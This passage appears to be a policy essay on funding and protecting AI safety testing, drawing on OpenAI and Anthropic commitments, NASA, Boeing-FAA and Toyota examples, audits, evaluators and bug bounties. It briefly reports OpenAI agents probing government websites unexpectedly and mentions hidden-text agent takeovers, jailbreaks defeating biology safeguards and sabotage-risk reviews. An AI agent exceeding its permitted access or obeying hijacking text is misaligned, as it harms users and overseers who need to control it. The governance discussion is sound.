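OpenAI has nevertheless paused twice in 2026. The August pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and the first results from Astra. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company stopped training its latest models in September, after its agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways. These pauses are better evidence that OpenAI is willing to give up launch time than any written commitment. But OpenAI decided on each pause after something alarming had happened, and it hasn't said how long it would delay a launch over a less embarrassing problem.

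The August measures also included resources for safety. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the 20% extra computing power its new monitoring used, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The company still has to supply that computing power from its own budget. If it comes out of each research team's existing allocation, a team with 100 units can do only about 83 units of its own work, and has a reason to argue that its runs don't need monitoring. If a central budget covers it, the team keeps all 100. Space on the new secure systems was also scarce, and OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in moving there. This is a small but concrete example of reserving capacity for safety, and it's easier to check than a percentage spread over four years.

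Anthropic has moved from a firm promise to pause towards published plans. The old promise in effect set aside unlimited launch time, since a pause would last until the safeguards were ready. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026) reports that the February revision replaced the binding halt with a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and let the company decide whether to continue. According to Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026), Anthropic explained that the AI industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. A careful company might reasonably refuse to promise unlimited delay while its rivals promise none, but it could still promise a limited amount, such as eight weeks for each major model. Anthropic's argument about rivals would be much weaker against a limited promise.

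The roadmap does commit Anthropic to specific work. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two of its goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for running them. Outsiders can tell whether a project has started, but that doesn't tell them whether it has five people or fifty. Later that month, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Those reviewers could ask whether the projects have enough staff and computing power.

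Constantin reported that in August Anthropic said it did not need to slow down as OpenAI had. Its safeguards might have been further ahead, or it might have looked less hard for risks, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

Google's framework, like the others, is mainly a set of conditions for release. Companies have an understandable reason to leave budgets out of these documents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a budget written into one would become a legal duty. That duty would also make the promise far more credible than one made in a blog post.

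### When a bigger safety budget buys more safety

People who want AI companies to be more careful often talk about increasing a company's "safety budget", meaning how much money, speed or usefulness it will give up to reduce risk. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* examines when this idea describes how developers make decisions.

Setting aside money and launch time in advance works for a company that shares safety advocates' concerns but is in a hurry, perhaps because a less careful rival is a year behind. Such a company will choose the measures that reduce risk most for the money and time they take, so a larger budget or a more efficient technique will reduce risk further. The approach can also work if the company cares less about the risk but has to bargain with people who understand it. For example, valuable employees might threaten to leave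 unless the company accepts safety measures up to a certain total of money and delay. If those employees choose the measures, they will pick the most effective ones.

The idea fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs about what is dangerous, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The company then looks for whatever will satisfy them with the least money and delay, as in Redwood Research's example of a company responding to internal criticism. Redwood thinks that both this situation and the one where the idea works will arise as AI becomes more dangerous, and that this one may well matter more.

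How a company chooses which findings to fix affects how much harm its remediation reserve prevents. Suppose a company has a $9 million reserve and four findings. Three cost $3 million each to fix, and fixing them would prevent $100 million, $40 million and $20 million of expected harm. The fourth costs $6 million to fix and would prevent only $10 million, but a newspaper has written about it. A company that ranks fixes by value for money pays for the first three and prevents $160 million of expected harm. A company that is mainly worried about its reputation fixes the publicised flaw, spends the remaining $3 million on the most serious of the others, and prevents $110 million. With a $12 million reserve, the second company would prevent $150 million, which is still less than the first prevented with $9 million.

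For a company like the second, Redwood Research suggests either trying to direct its wish to look safe towards measures that work, or campaigning for particular measures. Campaigners should consider how easy a request is to understand and verify, and what it would cost the company. Redwood also favours safety techniques that outsiders can test and that still work when a company isn't very sincere about them. By that standard, it is better to ask a company to monitor every training run in which a model uses tools than to spend 20% more on safety, because an outside auditor can pick a run and check that it was monitored.

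## Making finders independent of the launch, and preventing gaming

A reserve can pay for a fix only if somebody finds the flaw, and the sponsor may have a lot of influence over whether that happens. Suppose the tester in the running example works in the sponsor's unit. The sponsor, whose launch is at stake, then writes the tester's performance review, approves the computing time for tests and chooses who will test the next model. The tester can guess how a bad result would affect all three, so the sponsor doesn't have to threaten anyone.

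### Decisions the sponsor should not make

| Decision | What a sponsor could do with it | Who could decide instead |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and ratings | Mark down a tester who delayed a launch | A manager outside the product teams |
| Promotion | Call the tester a poor team player | A panel with no stake in the launch |
| Assignments | Move a persistent tester to a harmless project | The head of testing |
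| Access | Hand over the model late or incomplete | Nobody, if a written rule sets the date |
| Budget | Shrink the testing team after a bad result | The board or a central office, at least a year ahead |

The sponsor can still criticise a sloppy test, but should have to take the evidence to the tester's manager. Levitt and Snyder's model implies that a company can get honest warnings cheaply from people with no stake in the project. The company loses that advantage if the sponsor sets the tester's pay.

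Late access is probably the easiest of these tactics to overlook. A sponsor who hands over the finished model five days before launch hasn't punished anyone, but the testers don't have time to finish a four-week test. The company can prevent this by starting the four weeks on the day the testers get the model, so that a late handover delays the launch.

### Who paid NASA's safety staff

At NASA, the US space agency, a known problem with safety funding lasted for more than a decade. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, Congress made NASA set up separate safety offices, but the programmes they oversaw funded them, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). NASA created a safety office at its headquarters after the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, but safety staff at its field centres still depended on the programmes for funds. In 1990 the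 General Accounting Office, which audited federal spending, warned that these staff were therefore not entirely independent. NASA still had not centralised the funding when it lost *Columbia* in 2003.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* called for a Technical Engineering Authority with unusually specific powers. It would:

- set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body that could waive them
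- decide what counted as an anomaly
- verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch
- get its money directly from headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or programme cost.

The power to define an anomaly may be the most important of these. NASA's managers had come to treat foam loss as a maintenance issue, so they didn't have to justify flying with it. In an article by Warwick, board member Stephen Turcotte says, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

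NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority under its chief engineer, and a separate engineering centre to test and review programmes' work. But SpaceNews reported that in 2005 a technical assistant on the space station programme told senior managers there was "no buy-in at the grassroots level" for changes at the agency.

In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues used a computer model of NASA's organisation to analyse the risks of the new structure. Such a model depends on its assumptions about how people behave, but it can show how an authority might lose influence over time. For example, a few years without an accident could make the authority look unnecessary, and managers might then move its best engineers elsewhere.

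NASA later divided the role among technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, who report through a separate chain of command from the project manager. More than 20 years after *Columbia*, NASA's outside safety panel still listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges. According to Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, the panel said these authorities need adequate resources as well as independence from cost and schedule. It also worried about staff losses and uncertain budgets. Central funding protects safety staff from a resentful programme manager, but it doesn't protect them from cuts to the whole agency.

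It also can't protect them from a goal that the whole agency shares. In June 2024 two astronauts flew to the International Space Station in Starliner, a capsule built by Boeing, and its thrusters malfunctioned on the way. In February 2026 NASA admitted that its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions. Michigan Public (2026) reported that NASA's administrator blamed more than 30 launch attempts for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". Despite this pressure, NASA eventually decided to bring the capsule home empty.

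An AI company has a similar problem if its chief executive, board and investors all want the same launch. Moving testers out of the sponsor's unit makes them independent of the sponsor, but everyone above them may still want the launch to go ahead.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

American aircraft makers employ many of the people who check their aircraft. The aviation regulator, the FAA, authorises some of a manufacturer's staff to inspect aircraft, approve designs and witness tests on its behalf. Boeing has more than 1,000 of these staff, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a 2024 review by an expert panel that Congress ordered. They decide whether an aircraft meets the rules, but Boeing pays them and wants to deliver the aircraft.

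In 2020 the FAA alleged that some of these employees had reported to managers outside the approved structure, and that other Boeing managers had put undue pressure on members of the unit. Boeing agreed to pay about $1.2 million under FAA's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), which both sides signed in February 2021. After further review of the evidence, the FAA dropped an allegation that Boeing had retaliated against a manager in the unit for reporting undue pressure. This reduced the penalty by $33,333, an amount that would have been trivial for Boeing even if the FAA had proved retaliation.

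Boeing moved the unit away from its design engineers and business units in 2021, and appointed a neutral ombudsperson for its members in 2022. The expert panel concluded that the changes had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them:

- Managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that decide who goes on furlough.
- The supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career could also take part in the annual audit of that engineer's work for the FAA.
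- Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones.
- Some members said that their assignments had changed, without their asking, after they raised concerns about interference or retaliation.

Some employees told the panel that they had missed an expected raise after reporting safety concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. The panel's interviews can't show how often this happened or why, but they show that changing reporting lines does little if former managers still influence pay. Managers at the regulator can also undermine independence. FAA staff described cases in which their own managers had agreed with Boeing to overrule members of the unit without consulting them.

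The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations. In September 2025, it proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations that occurred between September 2023 and February 2024, after the reorganisation had begun (FAA, 2025). It said that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressured a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had found non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. Boeing paid, but according to Ryan (2026), the payment was not disclosed at the time.

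The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some of these aircraft in alternating weeks. Over eight months, the FAA found that production quality was similar in Boeing's weeks and its own, and in July 2026 it gave the job back to Boeing (FAA, 2026).

That is fairly good evidence that the company's inspectors did as well as the government's, at least while the FAA was watching them. But the figures would also match if both groups missed the same problems. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, found the FAA's methods ineffective, and in November 2026 the office opened another audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft makers. An AI company could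 run a similar comparison by having its own testers and an outside team test alternate releases. It should also plant a few known flaws to find out what both teams miss.

### How Toyota workers stop the line

Stop authority is the power to halt a launch or a process without the sponsor's consent. NASA told the *Columbia* investigators that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". The investigators found that this was not true in practice. A year earlier, a task force had proposed that an independent safety group hold one of three "keys" needed for a launch. That would have given the group a real veto, but only at the last moment, when stopping is most expensive.

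The carmaker Toyota made stopping work a routine part of its assembly lines:

1. Any worker who notices a problem, such as a bolt that won't tighten, pulls a cord. The worker doesn't need permission.
2. A light and a tune tell the team leader where to go. The leader looks after only a handful of workers, so can come at once.
3. The line keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed point at the end of the work station. If the worker and the leader solve the problem before then, the leader cancels the alert and the line never stops.
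4. If they can't solve it in time, that section of the line stops until they do.
5. The team later looks for the cause, so that the problem doesn't come back.

At Toyota's Kentucky plant in the early 1990s, a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times in a typical shift, and about one of those pulls stopped the line. Pulling the cord is mainly a request for help. Because it happens all day, nobody treats it as an accusation, and team leaders get plenty of practice responding. Managers also have reason to worry if pulls become less frequent, since workers may be letting faults go by.

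A tester whose only power is to block a $40 million launch will hardly ever use it. The company could instead let any tester pause the next stage of testing or training, with a named engineer required to respond within an hour. Work would stop only if the two hadn't resolved the problem by the next checkpoint. If each pause delayed work by a day and cost $200,000, 50 pauses would cost $10 million, which would be worthwhile if together they had more than a one-in-four chance of preventing one $40 million delay.

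The comparison with Toyota has limits. A worker can see whether a bolt is tight, and a fix often takes less than a minute, but a dangerous ability in a model may have no known fix. For findings like that, the company still needs someone outside the product team who can hold the launch for weeks.

### Internal audit

Independent testers look for flaws in the product, while internal auditors check whether the company's controls work, including its testing. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose that AI companies adopt internal auditing from banks and other listed firms. The head of audit would report directly to the board, which would approve a yearly audit plan.

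Auditors could examine the model, the systems around it (such as monitoring and access controls), or the way the company makes decisions. Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they delay launches most and go out of date fastest. Audits of decision-making are cheaper and stay valid for longer, but they can miss technical failures. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written procedures, but attackers exploited known flaws that it had not patched.

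A company can employ its own auditors or hire an outside firm. Its own auditors know the systems and can safely see confidential information, but outsiders may not trust a company to audit itself. Engineers who become auditors should wait before auditing controls they helped to design. An outside firm looks more independent, unless it also sells consultancy to the company. However, the company must either share sensitive information with the firm or limit what it can check. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit who brings in specialists when needed.

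METR, the outside evaluator in the OpenAI dispute, also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions rather than inspecting the sensitive evidence itself. This protected Anthropic's secrets, but METR had to trust the responses.

Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit could be about three releases out of date by the next audit. They suggest adding quick reviews of six to eight weeks, which would fit between two releases but give less certainty.

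### Outside evaluators

OpenAI let METR, an outside organisation, examine how it monitored its own AI agents. In October 2026 METR published the gaps it had found, and OpenAI widened its monitoring in response. One case can't show how often companies let outsiders publish unwelcome findings and then act on them, especially as companies choose whom to invite.

An outside evaluator may still depend on the sponsor for access to the next model and another contract, even though it doesn't need a promotion. Contractors in Boeing's unit similarly felt that how closely managers scrutinised their work depended on whether their reports were positive. An AI company could reduce this pressure by having its board choose the evaluator, signing a contract that covers several releases, and agreeing before anyone knows the results on what the evaluator may publish.

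### Paying outside finders

A company can also pay anyone who finds a flaw. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a public Safety Bug Bounty for flaws that could lead to abuse or harm but don't count as ordinary security holes. Examples include hidden text that takes over a user's AI agent, and other harmful actions by agents. OpenAI's older security bounty had paid rewards for 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

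People who report through a bounty don't depend on a sponsor for pay or promotion, so retaliation is less of a threat. But OpenAI decides which findings qualify for its bounty. It excludes most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, including those that only produce rude language or facts anyone could find online with a search engine. These limits keep trivial reports from overwhelming reviewers. SecurityWeek reported that Google recently had to pause some submissions to its open-source bounty, although it isn't clear why.

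The same limits can exclude serious flaws. To qualify, an attack that takes over an agent must work at least half the time. If an attack works one time in eight, an attacker who tries it on eight people still has about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also says it may reward a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A danger that nobody knows how to fix might not meet that condition, even though the company has more reason to hear about it.

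OpenAI handles some of the most dangerous jailbreaks through private programmes. In July 2026 it doubled the top reward in its biology programme from $25,000 to $50,000 for a single method that defeats the model's safeguards throughout a set test (OpenAI, 2026). Bounties suit flaws that outsiders can reproduce in a finished product, but they can't replace testers who see a model before release.

### How people game these systems, and what to do about it

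Every rule that rewards or measures findings gives someone a reason to distort them.

Testers may overrate the severity of their findings to get fixes funded, while sponsors will argue for lower ratings. The company can ask a second person, who doesn't know who the tester is or when the launch is, to rate a sample of findings by the same written criteria. If one tester's ratings are consistently higher than the second person's, the tester's manager should discuss it with them. The company shouldn't punish every difference, because testers would then understate risks they weren't sure about.

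A tester who gets credit for each report can turn one weakness into ten reports by rewording the attack. The company should count all reports with the same cause as one finding, and give more credit for a serious finding than for many minor ones. It should still record every report so that staff can look for patterns.

A tester who finds a flaw in December, when the year's reserve has run out, may wait until January to report it. The company can prevent this by funding findings in order of seriousness, letting urgent ones draw on next year's money, and checking reports against the dates in its test logs. Outside finders can also have a reason to wait. Suppose someone knew of a suitable biology jailbreak before July and expected OpenAI to double the reward. They would have expected to earn more by waiting if they thought there was more than a 50% chance that nobody else would claim it first.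 A company that raises a reward can remove this incentive by also paying the higher rate for reports from the previous few months.

**Premature closure.** Fix owners with a deadline may close a finding before the fix works, as happened at Davis-Besse. Besides having someone else confirm each serious fix, the company can have an auditor retest a random sample of closed findings. If one in five still has the flaw, an auditor who retests five a month has a 67% chance of catching at least one in the first month and a 96% chance within three months.

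**Low report counts rewarded as safety.** A low count may just mean that nobody looked hard. To find out, the company can have two teams test the same product without sharing results. If one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15 and they have 10 in common, then the first team found two thirds of the flaws known to the second. If it also found about two thirds of all the flaws, there are about 30 in total:

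estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

The teams have found 25 different flaws between them, so about five probably remain. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The true number is likely to be higher, because flaws that are hard for one team to find tend to be hard for the other too. But when the teams find few of the same flaws, a low count clearly doesn't mean the product is safe.

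### A small set of measures

When the expert panel asked Boeing for figures showing whether its efforts to protect the unit's decisions had worked, Boeing supplied none. Boeing counted how many employees completed its safety training but didn't measure what they learned. Product safety made up about 4% of executives' annual bonus award for 2022. An executive could therefore have scored well on Boeing's measures without knowing whether the unit's members felt free to reject an aircraft.

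An AI company could learn more from a few figures, with a check on each:

| Measure | How someone could improve it dishonestly | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to closure for serious findings | Close them early | Share of closed findings that fail a retest |
| Share of serious findings funded within 30 days | Downgrade the expensive ones | Number downgraded, and who asked for it |
| Share of serious flaws that the company found before outsiders or users did | Dispute that outsiders' findings are serious | Second rating by someone independent |
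| Promotion rate of finders compared with similar colleagues | Promote only finders of harmless flaws | Separate figure for those who delayed a launch |

The board should see these figures directly. The organisation shouldn't use them to set bonuses, at least at first, because people try much harder to game a measure when their pay depends on it.

Comparing promotion rates, suggested earlier as a way to detect hidden penalties, takes time to give a clear answer. Suppose 40 people have reported serious flaws, and the company normally promotes 20% of similar staff in a year. Without any bias, it would be expected to promote about eight of them, but there is still about an 8% chance that it would promote four or fewer. A small company would need to combine several years of data, and should meanwhile look at individual cases. It would also need to compare people who reported flaws with colleagues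 who had performed similarly before the reports, since later ratings may already reflect a sponsor's annoyance.

### What independence costs

Testers who are too separate from engineers may not learn enough to find the flaws. Some members of Boeing's unit who worked far from its main sites felt isolated and poorly supported. Other employees hesitated to discuss compliance with members of the unit, and some saw heated technical arguments as interference. The expert panel thought the lack of open discussion during design might be hampering the engineering. A rule that protects testers from pressure can also discourage conversations that would alert them to problems early.

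Separation can also stop a warning from reaching the people who make the decision. During *Columbia*'s last flight, a team of engineers studied the damage the foam might have caused. The accident board said the team was well led and had the right expertise, but little direct connection to the managers running the mission. The board blamed this lack of connection more than anything else for the poor communication about the foam.

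The share of flaws that a company hears about is the share its testers find multiplied by the share of those flaws that they report fully.

| Arrangement | Flaws found | Of those, reported fully | Flaws the company hears about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers work in the sponsor's team and report to the sponsor | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Testers work in a separate department | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Testers work alongside the engineers but have a separate boss and budget | 75% | 85% | 64% |

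With these figures, complete separation is only slightly better than none, and the mixed arrangement is much better than either. The result depends on testers keeping most of their honesty while they work beside people they like. Some will lose it, so the company should rotate testers between products every year or two, although it will lose some of their knowledge with each move.

Engineers may also leave safety to the independent team. A National Academies committee that reviewed the shuttle after *Challenger* argued that programme managers must be responsible for managing risk, because safety organisations don't control the means of reducing it. In this design, the product team should likewise be responsible for the fix, while someone independent tests the product, rates the finding and confirms that the fix works.

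A start-up with 30 employees can't give its two testers a separate department, and its chief executive probably sponsors every launch. It could still ask a board member to approve the testers' pay and meet with them without the chief executive. It could also hire an outside evaluator for its riskiest releases.
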